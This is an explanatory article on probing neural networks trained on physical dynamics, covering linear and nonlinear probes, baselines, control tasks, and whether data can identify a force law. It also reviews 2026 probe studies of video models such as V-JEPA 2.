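# Probing models trained on physical dynamics: state variables and governing laws

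## What does it mean to probe a model for physics?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A researcher records these numbers from a trained network, then trains a second, much smaller model to predict a quantity of interest from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these small models "probes" and compared them to thermometers, because they can be placed at many points in a network and do not change what they measure. Their networks classified images, but other researchers have since probed networks that predict motion, such as that of orbiting planets, swinging pendulums or balls rolling in a video, where the quantities of interest are positions, velocities and forces.

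A simple readout might recover a planet's velocity from a network that received only positions. Whether the network has then learned some physics depends on what "some physics" means, and a single planet is enough to define the terms.

### One planet and its law

Take a planet that moves in a plane around a star, and let the star stay put at the origin. At any moment the planet has a position r = (x, y) and a velocity v. Together these four numbers are its *state*: they describe the system at one instant. The strength of the star's pull, GM (the gravitational constant times the star's mass), also affects the motion, but it stays the same throughout, and a fixed property of this kind is a *parameter*. The *governing law* gives the change in the state from any state:

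$$\frac{d^2\mathbf{r}}{dt^2} = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|^3}$$

The left side is the acceleration. The right side is a vector that points from the planet to the star and has length GM/r², where r is the distance. In units where GM = 1, a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the star at a rate of 1, and a planet at distance 2 at a rate of 1/4. Given the state at one moment, the law determines the rest of the path. (The bookkeeping varies a little. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, count the masses as part of the state.)

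Force and energy are *derived quantities*, meaning that they can be calculated from the state and the parameters. The force on a planet of mass m has size GMm/r². The energy per unit of mass is |v|²/2 − GM/r, which stays constant along the orbit even though both terms vary. The force at a given moment is a vector, whereas the force law is the function that assigns a force to every position, including positions the planet never visits.

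Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, define recovering a law as estimating the rate of change of the state over a region of states that the researcher declares in advance. The estimate must also be correct at points absent from the training trajectories. They do not require a formula, because different expressions can define the same function. This is sensible for neural networks, which contain weights rather than equations.

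### Learning to predict the next step

Researchers usually get their training data from a simulator. In *From Kepler to Newton*, for instance, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) integrated the equation above with GM = 1 for orbits of random size, elongation and orientation, and recorded each planet's position at 100 moments spaced 0.2 time units apart. The widest orbit takes a little under 18 time units to complete, so every recorded path goes around the star at least once.

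The network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In *next-step prediction*, it receives the positions so far and estimates the next one. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared distance between that estimate and the simulated position. For a longer forecast, one feeds each estimate back in as if it were an observation. Vafa and colleagues instead cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and trained their network to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. In both versions, the network is given no velocities, forces or masses and is trained only to predict the next position.

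Video models have looser training objectives. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of networks. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting an abstract representation of patches missing from a clip, either because training masked them or because they lie in the future. VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing the pixels of masked patches. Both can involve filling a gap in the middle of a clip, which is not strictly forecasting. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) probed Wan 2.2, a video generator that trains by removing noise from corrupted clips. All of these models can learn without labels for an object's position or speed.

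### Two ways to get an orbit right

We can't tell from an accurate prediction of a planet's next position how the network arrived at it. The history of astronomy offers two different routes. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a force that acts at every moment. Vafa and colleagues drew new attention to this contrast when they tested whether an accurate orbit predictor had learned Newton's law, and Liu and colleagues used it to distinguish two kinds of predictor.

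A *Keplerian model* fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions and predicts future positions along it. If the star's location is known, three positions are enough to determine the ellipse, and their times determine how fast the planet moves along it. More positions help when the observations are noisy.

A *Newtonian model* can ignore almost all of that history. The last two positions give the velocity, the law gives the acceleration, and for a short time step Δt the next position follows:

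$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose GM = 1 and the planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which matches the circular orbit to three decimals.

On an undisturbed orbit the two methods give the same outputs, and they differ only when conditions change. If something knocks the planet, the old ellipse no longer describes its path, but the Newtonian calculation continues from the new velocity with the same rule. If a second star arrives, the path is in general no longer an ellipse. Newton's rule can cover this case with one more term of the same form, which Kepler's method has no way to include, although a network trained on single stars would not add that term unprompted.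 Liu and colleagues speculate (their word) that a model must grasp the mechanism to predict situations far outside its training data.

### Fitting a probe

The search for either kind of calculation inside a network starts with its hidden states. A transformer processes its input in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of activations, called a *hidden state*, for each position in the input. In the Large version of V-JEPA 2, each hidden state has 1,024 entries, and a 16-frame clip produces 1,568 hidden states per layer, one for each small block of space and time. Joseph and colleagues mostly averaged these to get a single vector per layer for each clip.

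The procedure for a *linear probe* on the planet's sideways velocity would go like this. Run the trained network, with its weights frozen, on many simulated orbits. At one chosen layer, save the hidden state h at each moment, and next to it the true velocity y, which the simulator supplies exactly. Then find weights w and an offset b such that the weighted sum w·h + b comes close to y, by minimising

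$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\,|\mathbf{w}|^2$$

The second term makes this *ridge regression*. It penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with a thousand inputs to fit chance patterns in its training data.

The next step is to score the probe on orbits it has not seen. Each trajectory must go entirely into either the fitting set or the scoring set, because successive moments of one orbit are nearly identical, and a probe fitted to one would almost automatically do well on the other. Jain and Wu split by video for this or a similar reason. *PhyLatent* (2026), a study of world models for control, describes a typical arrangement, with 70% of the episodes for fitting, 30% for scoring, and three random splits.

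The usual score is R², the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data. Scores near 1 can make a probe look a bit more accurate than it is. At R² = 0.9 the typical error is still about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation; at 0.99 it is 10%, and at 0.999 about 3%. A quantity with a high held-out score is called *decodable*, though there is no agreed threshold for "high".

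Finally, researchers repeat all this at every layer. Alain and Bengio did so for ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels named the wrong category 99% of the time, a probe after the first block 94% of the time, and a probe after the last block only 31%. The later layers had rearranged information about the picture into a form that a weighted sum can extract. They had not added any, since each layer computes only from the previous layer's output. A linear probe measures how much information is in this form, and researchers favour it because the next layer of the network could extract the same information just as easily. Neuroscientists reason in the same way about brain recordings and call information in this form "explicit", according to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018).

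Some of that rearranging happens without any learning. In a small digit classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the untrained network's random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe score therefore needs a *baseline*, the score of the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network.

### When the probe does the work

A *nonlinear probe* replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses one with a 256-dimensional middle layer alongside a ridge probe. Where the nonlinear score improves but the linear score gets worse, the paper interprets the information as present but entangled with other information. Nonlinear probes have an advantage here because a linear probe can miss structure that isn't linear, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points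 out.

A flexible probe, however, can do the physics itself. If a hidden state contains only the planet's coordinates x and y, a linear probe for the strength of the force will do badly across orbits of different sizes, because no weighted sum of x and y equals 1/(x² + y²). A small neural network with enough labelled examples will learn the formula, or something close to it, and score well, even though the predictor may never have performed the calculation. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites language research showing that a still more flexible probe can memorise labels outright, even random ones. Jain and Wu guarded against this by refitting every probe on shuffled labels, which a probe that only reads out information from the hidden state should fail to predict.

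Experiments support this worry. When Jain and Wu switched from linear to nonlinear probes on Wan 2.2, the gap between the trained network and a randomly initialised one narrowed. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) gives a more striking example, from a network that predicts video of a pendulum. In six untrained copies of the network, which had learned nothing about energy, polynomial functions of the hidden state correlated with the pendulum's energy at up to 0.908.

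### Three claims

Suppose a linear probe recovers the planet's velocity at R² = 0.99 on unseen orbits, well above its baseline. This supports the claim that the velocity is *decodable* from the hidden state, and a probe is the right tool for testing that claim.

A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the velocity, meaning that its next prediction depends on the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. Probing alone does not show this, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses. Testing it requires changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the predicted position moves accordingly. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) decoded a pendulum's energy from a predictor at R² = 1.00, but when they replaced that component with its value from a different state, the next-state prediction barely changed.

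An even stronger claim is that the model *has the law*, meaning that its predictions follow the governing rule throughout a stated range of conditions. A model could use an accurate velocity but combine it with the wrong force, or with no force. Testing this claim requires conditions where rival rules give different predictions.

Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. An equation of motion needs a starting state before it can predict anything, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found that a model can fail separately at reproducing a law, inferring the state from pixels, or carrying the state forward. When they gave HunyuanVideo, one of their video generators, a single frame of an object hanging at 60° from a pivot, it left the object motionless. When they gave it two seconds of physically correct swinging that ended in the same pose,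 the object swung, and its period increased with the size of the swing, as a real pendulum's does.

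## Why does decoding the state not settle which law a model learned?

A probe may recover a planet's velocity because the input already contains it. The difference between two successive recorded positions, divided by the time between them, is the planet's average velocity over that interval. A linear probe can do this calculation because it computes weighted sums. It can recover acceleration in much the same way, so decoding acceleration need not mean the model has learned a force law, even though acceleration is what such a law is supposed to supply.

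### Acceleration from three positions

Write r(t) for the position at time t and Δt for the interval between recordings. If the motion is smooth, the positions just after and just before t are

$$\mathbf{r}(t\pm\Delta t)=\mathbf{r}(t)\pm\mathbf{v}(t)\,\Delta t+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2\pm\dots$$

where v is the velocity and a the acceleration. When we add the two versions, the velocity terms cancel. Rearranging what remains gives the *second difference*:

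$$\mathbf{a}(t)\approx\frac{\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t)-2\,\mathbf{r}(t)+\mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}$$

On the circular orbit used earlier, with r = 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, three successive positions are (0.980067, −0.198669), (1, 0) and (0.980067, 0.198669). The y-coordinates cancel, and the x-coordinates give an acceleration of (0.980067 − 2 + 0.980067)/0.04 = −0.997. This is 99.7% of the true acceleration, which is −1, toward the star.

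This calculation uses neither GM nor the inverse-square law, so it would work equally well for a ball on a string or a car on a roundabout.

Now suppose that a hidden state h keeps three positions *linearly*, meaning that a weighted sum of its entries returns each of them: r(t + kΔt) = W_k h + b_k for k = −1, 0 and 1. Substituting these into the second difference gives

$$\mathbf{a}(t)\approx\frac{1}{\Delta t^2}\left(W_{1}-2W_{0}+W_{-1}\right)\mathbf{h}+\text{constant}$$

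This is again a weighted sum of the entries of h, so a linear probe can find it even if the network never calculated an acceleration.

At time t the network has not yet received r(t + Δt), but it is trained to predict it. If its output layer is linear, the last hidden state of an accurate predictor must contain the next position in linear form. A linear probe can then recover the acceleration if that state also retains the current and previous positions in linear form. This applies to a Keplerian model, which never computes a force, as much as to a Newtonian one. The acceleration can also be estimated from only the positions already received. On the same orbit, the combination 2r(t) − 5r(t−Δt) + 4r(t−2Δt) − r(t−3Δt), divided by Δt², gives 1.036 times the true acceleration.

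The shortcut amplifies errors in position. The second difference combines errors from three positions, and dividing by Δt² = 0.04 multiplies them by 25. If the hidden state stores each coordinate with a random error of 0.01, the estimated acceleration is off by about 0.6 per coordinate, against a true acceleration of 1. A network could therefore score almost perfectly on position and poorly on acceleration just because it stores positions a little coarsely, and the low score would not be evidence about which law it learned either.

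How well simple differences between positions approximate velocity and acceleration also depends on the time step. Vafa and colleagues recorded half of their simulated planetary systems at one-week intervals and half at six-month intervals. For a planet on a circular orbit with a period of one year, the second difference gives 0.999 of the true acceleration at weekly intervals and 0.405 at six-month intervals. Velocity is even harder to recover at six months, because the planet appears alternately at two opposite points of its circle, which fits both a clockwise and an anticlockwise orbit. Decoding the state is more of an achievement when simple differences are this inaccurate, or when the input consists of pixels.

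### What the score needs to beat

A probe score means little unless we know how well a probe on the raw input would score. A fair raw-input baseline includes as many past observations as the network can use. A baseline that contains only the current position will do badly on velocity, so almost any hidden state will look good by comparison. The same applies to video, because a single frame shows where a ball is but usually not how fast it is moving. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compared pixel-based models of a cart balancing a pole that received either one frame or three, with or without the true velocity as a separate input.

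For an orbit predictor that receives exact coordinates at short intervals, this baseline is close to perfect. The trained network can hardly beat it, so a state probe provides almost no evidence about learning. When the input is pixels, the baseline is usually much weaker, because no weighted sum of brightness values gives the position of an arbitrary object against an arbitrary background.

The other baseline is the untrained network. Jain and Wu found that a randomly initialised copy of Wan 2.2 still scored above chance on physical state. They attribute this to the spatial layout of its input, which random weights do not destroy. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. After training, its linear probe identified direction correctly 64.7% of the time. That is about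 40 percentage points above the 25% that the paper lists for a random policy, but only 10 points above the 54.7% reached with an untrained encoder. In the run that the paper reports in detail, the probe's accuracy after 5,000 training steps was 51.0%, lower than with no training.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical result about random features to explain why random weights help with decoding. Each unit of an untrained network computes some arbitrary curved function of the input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any sufficiently smooth target, so the decodability comes from the number of units.

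In their simulation, they drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small two-layer network. They then used a linear probe to recover the original pair. The probe reached an R² of roughly 1 on an untrained network about 100 units wide, as good as on a trained one. The hidden states of V-JEPA 2 Large are about ten times as wide. Nothing in the simulation moves, so neither network could have learned a law of motion from it.

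The result also weakens a common reason for trusting linear probes, which is that they can't compute a quantity like 1/r² from a planet's coordinates themselves. A wide untrained layer may contain enough nonlinear functions of those coordinates for a linear probe to approximate 1/r² with a weighted sum of them, even though the network has learned nothing.

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the probe backwards, by predicting the hidden state from the true quantities and measuring how much of its variation they explain. At a width of 1,024, the trained networks scored 0.99 on this reverse test with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it, although the ordinary probe gave 1.000 in both cases. The untrained networks levelled off near 0.2. In six pretrained vision models, training had produced more structure than random features would, but the chosen quantities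 did not dominate the hidden states. However, a network that represents a quantity faithfully along a curve will score low on the reverse test, and a high score shows only that the physical state accounts for much of the hidden state, not that the network has learned a law.

### Control tasks

The baselines so far vary the probe's input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, varied the target instead, to find out how much the probe can learn by itself. The usual task was to predict the part of speech of each word in English text from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

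| Probe | Accuracy on part of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network learned a meaningless task almost as well as the real one, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though the two probes are equally good by the usual measure. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The better layer also depended on the measure. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second gave higher selectivity.

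Hewitt and Liang's control task is different from shuffling the labels, although later work often treats them as the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If a researcher shuffles the velocities among all the recorded moments, the probe can memorise its fitting data, but what it memorises won't help it on new trajectories. Its held-out score should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information has leaked from the fitting set to the scoring set. Jain and Wu used this kind of control, as did Liao and Cao. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words reappear in the held-out text, so memorising helps there too, and the score measures how well the probe does it.

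Orbit data has no words to give random labels to, so an equivalent test could divide the plane into small cells, assign each cell a random acceleration, and train the probe to report the value for the planet's current cell. If the probe learns this random field about as well as the real inverse-square field, it would probably have learned the real one from its training labels too, regardless of what the network computed.

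*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too easy and unlike real language, because when each word has a fixed random label, the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The method assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, yet a hidden state that identifies the word already contains most of what a lookup table needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore scores probes by description length, which reflects the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy. Controls are still worth running, but a single selectivity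 figure can't show that a probe is valid.

### Two laws, one orbit

If a network passes all of these checks, we know that its hidden states contain the planet's position and velocity because of training, and that the probe isn't computing them itself. We still don't know which law the network learned, and in some cases we couldn't determine it from any fact about the training data.

Yuan and Liu give a simple example. Under inverse-square attraction, a planet at distance r from the centre accelerates towards it at 1/r², in units where GM = 1. Under a *linear restoring force*, which behaves like an ideal spring of zero natural length, the planet accelerates towards the centre at r. The first pull weakens with distance and the second grows, but both accelerations equal 1 at r = 1.

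If the planet starts at radius 1 with a sideways speed of 1, it needs an inward acceleration of exactly 1 to move in a circle. Both laws give that acceleration at radius 1, so the planet follows the same circle and has the same position at every moment under either law.

Simulators running the two laws would produce identical data. Networks trained on the data from each would also be identical, given the same starting weights and the same order of training, so every probe would score the same on both. This includes a probe for acceleration, since the planet's acceleration along the circle is the same under both laws. The circular orbit only shows the acceleration at one distance, where the two laws agree, and not at other distances, where they differ.

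Yuan and Liu write down a continuous family of such curves that mixes the two laws in any proportion, and each member produces the same circle. So does any other attraction that equals 1 at radius 1.

The two laws give different motion if the planet starts at a different radius. Released from rest at radius 2, it accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the restoring force.

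| Situation | Inverse-square attraction | Linear restoring force |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration at radius 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period of a circular orbit at radius 1 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Acceleration at radius 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Period of a circular orbit at radius 2 | 17.8 | 6.28 |
| Place of the attracting centre in an elongated orbit | A focus of the ellipse | The middle of the ellipse |

More data from the circular orbit would not have helped. Yuan and Liu calculated how often an observer would pick the wrong law if each reading of the planet's distance had a random error of 0.1. An observer who watched only the circular orbit would have a 50% chance of error, however long they watched. A single reading taken 0.4 time units after a release from radius 2 lowers that chance to 24.5%, and sixteen such releases lower it to 0.3%.

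### When the data can identify a law

Yuan and Liu turn this into a general condition. Their setting has a class of candidate laws, an uncertain sensor, and a catalogue of permitted experiments, each with a cost and a known level of noise. They prove that an experimenter with a growing budget can make the error in the estimated law as small as desired, whichever candidate is true, exactly when every pair of different laws gives different average readings in at least one permitted experiment. (The proof assumes that the class is *compact*. Roughly, a finite list of candidates must be able to approximate all of them to any chosen precision.)

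The condition is necessary because if two laws produce the same readings in every permitted experiment, any procedure returns the same estimate whichever law is true, and one estimate can't be close to two different laws. With only the circular orbit available, averaging the two laws gives the smallest possible worst-case error over radii from 1 to 2, a mean squared error of about 0.31 under either law. The averaged law predicts an acceleration of 1.125 at radius 2, which is wrong under both.

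The proof of the other direction is constructive. One finds experiments that separate the candidates, repeats them until the noise averages out, and picks the candidate whose predicted readings best match the observed ones. This might take an enormous amount of computation, and Yuan and Liu don't propose it as a training method.

Even when two laws can be told apart in principle, doing so may take many observations in practice. If the planet starts from rest at radius 2 and the observer reads its distance after 0.6 time units, three releases are enough to tell the two laws apart with at most a 1% chance of error. Reading after 0.2 time units requires 179 releases. If the planet starts at a radius of about 1.031, it is at the same distance after 0.6 time units under both laws. An extra reading halfway through can distinguish them, but the difference is so small that the observer would need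 22,772 releases.

These figures assume that only two laws are possible. Recovering an unknown function is much harder, because a more accurate estimate must also capture finer detail. In the simplest case that Yuan and Liu analyse, a single quantity whose rate of change depends only on its current value, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many measurements. It would take only 8 times as many if the experimenter could measure the rate of change directly, because estimating a rate from two nearby readings amplifies their noise, as in the second difference.

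A network trained on recorded orbits has no catalogue to choose from and has only the recordings as evidence. The necessary half of the condition still applies, so if two laws fit the recordings equally well, neither a larger network nor longer training can determine which is correct. The sufficient half is less useful here because it assumes experiments with known physical references, and Yuan and Liu state that it does not cover passive video. Even where the data do determine the law, the theorem guarantees only that some procedure can find it, and a transformer may not learn by that procedure.

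### Unknown units

A different sort of ambiguity comes from the measuring instrument. In Yuan and Liu's example, an experimenter applies a push u to a system with state x, and a sensor reports y:

$$\dot{x}=-x+g\,u,\qquad y=c\,x$$

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, g is how strongly the system responds to the push, and c is the sensor's *gain*, the factor by which it scales what it measures. Multiplying the first equation by c gives ẏ = −y + cg·u, so the readings depend on c and g only through their product. A system that responds twice as strongly, measured by a sensor half as sensitive, gives the same readings for every possible push.

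Varying the pushes can't resolve this. The experimenter has to *calibrate* the sensor by putting the system in a known state and recording the sensor's reading. In Yuan and Liu's simulation, the error in the law never fell below 0.0076 without calibration, however many experiments they allowed. With calibration, it fell to 0.0000025. The predicted readings were equally good in both cases, because those predictions don't depend on knowing g.

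Orbits have the same problem if the unit of length is unknown. If every distance is doubled and the times stay the same, the inverse-square law still holds with GM eight times as large. A video of a planetary system with no scale bar could therefore reveal the form of the law but not the value of GM in physical units.

A probe can hide this because its labels come from the simulator in metres or astronomical units. Fitting the probe therefore calibrates the hidden state to those units, at least if the camera has the same scale in every clip. The probe then outputs distances in those units even though the network was never given them. Yuan and Liu similarly warn that putting physical names on a model's internal variables does not turn a model of the readings into a recovered physical law.

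### Masses that leave no trace

Some parameters don't affect the observed motion at all, and the planet's own mass is one of them. By Newton's second law, the planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass m:

$$a=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2}=\frac{GM}{r^2}$$

A planet's mass doesn't affect its orbit around a fixed star, because doubling the mass doubles both the gravitational force on the planet and the force required to keep it on the same path. So neither a model nor an astronomer with perfect instruments could infer the planet's mass from its orbit alone. Astronomers measure a planet's mass from its effects on other bodies, such as moons, neighbouring planets or the star itself.

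The star's mass does affect how an orbit's size relates to its period. For an elliptical orbit with period T and a long axis of length 2A, Newton's form of Kepler's third law gives GM = 4π²A³/T². For example, a circular orbit with radius 1 and period 2π gives GM = 1. A model could therefore infer GM from an orbit's size and period, and a probe might reasonably look for it, provided that GM varies in the data. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, however, every star has GM = 1, so the true value has no variance to explain and R² is undefined.

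Vafa and colleagues, who count the masses as part of the state, later trained their orbit predictor to output the force Gm₁m₂/r², which contains the planet's mass as a factor. Their simulations leave out the small pull of the planets on one another, so a planet's mass can't be inferred from its effect on its neighbors. The mass also affects the star's recoil, if the simulator includes it, but Jupiter moves the Sun around a circle with a radius of only about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), while the bins in which the model receives its coordinates are about 0.014 units wide. A model with a correct law for acceleration would still have to guess the planet's mass to compute the force, unless the mass could be inferred from the labels in its new training data. Acceleration, which is the force per unit of planet mass, would be a fairer target.

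In video, mass has the opposite problem, because a probe may find it where the motion doesn't reveal it. Each of the 24 everyday objects in Jain and Wu's benchmark has a file that sets its mass, friction, bounciness, shape and size, so every watermelon has the same mass. Jain and Wu did not probe for mass, but a probe on these clips could score well even if the hidden state only identified the object. In free fall, identifying the object would be the only way to score well, since its mass cancels just as a planet's does. In a collision, the lighter object's velocity changes more, but this reveals only the ratio of the two masses.

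Hewitt and Liang's control task fits this case better than orbits because objects recur, as words do. The task would assign each object a random "mass", keep it the same in every clip, and refit the probe. If the probe predicts the random masses as well as the real ones, it is recognising objects. Testing on unfamiliar objects is stricter, but a probe can still learn to predict mass from size, since bigger things tend to be heavier. The cleanest design would use clips in which objects that look the same and differ only in mass, such as a hollow and a solid ball of the same size and colour, collide with something.

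### Varied orbits

A good objection to the two-laws example is that real training sets include elongated orbits, which cover many distances, rather than a single circle. On an ellipse with A = 1 and an eccentricity of 0.5, the planet's distance from the star ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and its acceleration falls from 4 to 0.44 over that range. Every three successive positions give an estimate of the acceleration at a known distance, so a record of 100 positions gives 98 points on the curve of acceleration against distance, where a circular orbit gives only one. The estimates are rougher near the star, where the planet moves quickly, but an acceleration that falls ninefold with distance is still hard to confuse with one that rises threefold.

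Circular orbits can also distinguish the two laws if several planets orbit the same star. With planets at radius 1 and radius 2, the outer one takes 2.8 times as long to complete an orbit under the inverse-square law, while both take the same time under the restoring force. One planet per star on a circular orbit would not be enough if the stars' masses were unknown, because either law could fit any period with a suitable choice of mass.

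So varied data can determine the law, but only over the range of distances that the planets visit. A law that changed form beyond the widest orbit would fit the data equally well. The data also determine the law only among reasonable candidates, such as laws in which the pull depends on distance alone and varies smoothly. Neither limit justifies errors in a model's force at distances that appear thousands of times in its training data.

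Vafa and colleagues chose their starting conditions to match the orbit shapes of known planets around other stars, and trained on ten million sequences, many with several planets around one star. Leaving aside the planet's mass, data like these are enough to distinguish an inverse-square force from a spring force, so ambiguous data would not explain a network's failure to learn the law.

A network that learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's force law would predict these orbits just as well, and a linear probe could still get velocity and acceleration from the positions it stores. Vafa and colleagues note that when several accounts of the state can all be predicted from a network's hidden states, a standard probe can't show which one the network uses. If a predictor fails to learn a law that is identifiable from the data, the explanation has to lie in its design or training. The training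 objective is an obvious candidate because it rewards the ellipse and the force law equally.

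## What have probes for physical state found in video models?

Video is a harder test for state probes than exact coordinates are. In 2026 several groups probed large pretrained video models for speed, direction, mass, gravity and physical plausibility. They recovered most of these, often with an R² above 0.9. But their results on velocity conflict, and few of their test videos involve a law that the probes could have tested.

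### Speed early, direction later

Joseph and colleagues showed two kinds of video to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The first kind came from IntPhys, a dataset of matched clips in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing or changing from a cube into a cone. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the impossible clips from the possible ones.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance (about 50%) in the early layers, then jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone". Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one.

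The name slightly overstates the finding. A probe that detects shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects, classifying images and classifying everyday actions did not. At that depth, the model seems to become sensitive to whether a whole clip is coherent over time, which it needs for physics but also for many other tasks.

For the second kind of video, Joseph and colleagues rendered a single ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above. In 392 clips it kept a constant speed, and in 280 it accelerated from rest. Linear probes recovered the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but recovered its direction of motion reliably only from the emergence zone onwards.

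Direction emerges late because early layers store it locally. Before the emergence zone, a single patch of the frame doesn't contain enough information to determine the ball's direction. Individual patches abruptly become sufficient between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, and a probe fitted on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. The timing was the same in CLEVRER, a dataset of scenes with several moving objects, but the scores were far lower. The charts of velocity R² for individual objects only go up to about 0.35.

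Joseph and colleagues compared layers with one another rather than with raw pixels or an untrained encoder. The jump in probe performance for direction is still informative, because the earlier layers serve as a baseline. The probes' success on speed in early layers is harder to interpret, because a probe on the input might have done nearly as well.

### Five properties of a physics engine

A *physics engine*, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game, keeps a short list of state variables and updates them with explicit rules. Some cognitive scientists think people predict everyday motion with something similar, while others think people rely on rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues turned the physics-engine view into five predictions about hidden states and found evidence against all of them.

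| A physics engine would have | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Acceleration calculated from velocity | Acceleration is decodable as early as velocity |
| Motion stored as horizontal and vertical components | Speed and direction emerge separately |
| The same motion variables reused across tasks | Direction and impossible events have nearly orthogonal subspaces |
| A few dimensions for each variable | Direction takes up tens of dimensions |
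| A separate slot for each object | Direction becomes decodable from patches across the frame |

The toy-ball clips can't support the first row. In the accelerating clips, the ball starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate a for the 0.625 seconds between the first and last frames, so it travels a distance of 0.195a at an average speed of 0.313a. Because distance, average speed and acceleration are proportional, a linear probe for one is also a probe for the other two. Acceleration would be decodable as early as speed whether or not the network calculates one from the other.

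The second row is also weak evidence, because a network that separates speed from direction could still apply Newton's law, which works just as well in polar coordinates.

In the third row, a *subspace* is the set of directions in the hidden state that a group of probes reads. The angles between the subspace for direction of motion and the one for impossible events averaged about 70° to 75° over most layers, and the two subspaces overlapped by 7–13%. Random subspaces of the same sizes would overlap by 6–13%, so the measured overlap is no more than expected by chance. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction of motion when it distinguishes possible from impossible events.

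The geometry does not establish that conclusion. A network could use a ball's direction to predict where the ball should be, then compare the prediction with the ball's actual position. The size of the mismatch would be a new quantity, which the network could store in a subspace orthogonal to the one for direction.

Their attention experiment is better evidence that the two abilities are at least partly separate. When they stopped attention heads in the emergence zone from using patches nearby in both space and time, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. When they instead blocked all patches within three time steps, the R² for direction was still 0.83, but accuracy on impossible events fell to 51.9%, about chance. The probe for impossible events must therefore depend on more than the direction of motion. Accuracy on still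 images barely changed in the first case and fell about three percentage points in the second.

To count dimensions for the fourth row, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the information it used from the hidden states, and repeated this until new probes failed. In the emergence zone, they could still decode direction until they had removed roughly 40–50 features. Shifting the hidden state along one probe's vector had little effect on the decoded direction, but shifting it along 20 probes' vectors together brought the decoded direction to within 11.9° of a chosen target, compared with 82.9° without any shift.

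Those angles came from a second probe, fitted on different clips. They show that the edit changed the representation consistently, but nobody checked whether it also changed V-JEPA 2's predictions of the future.

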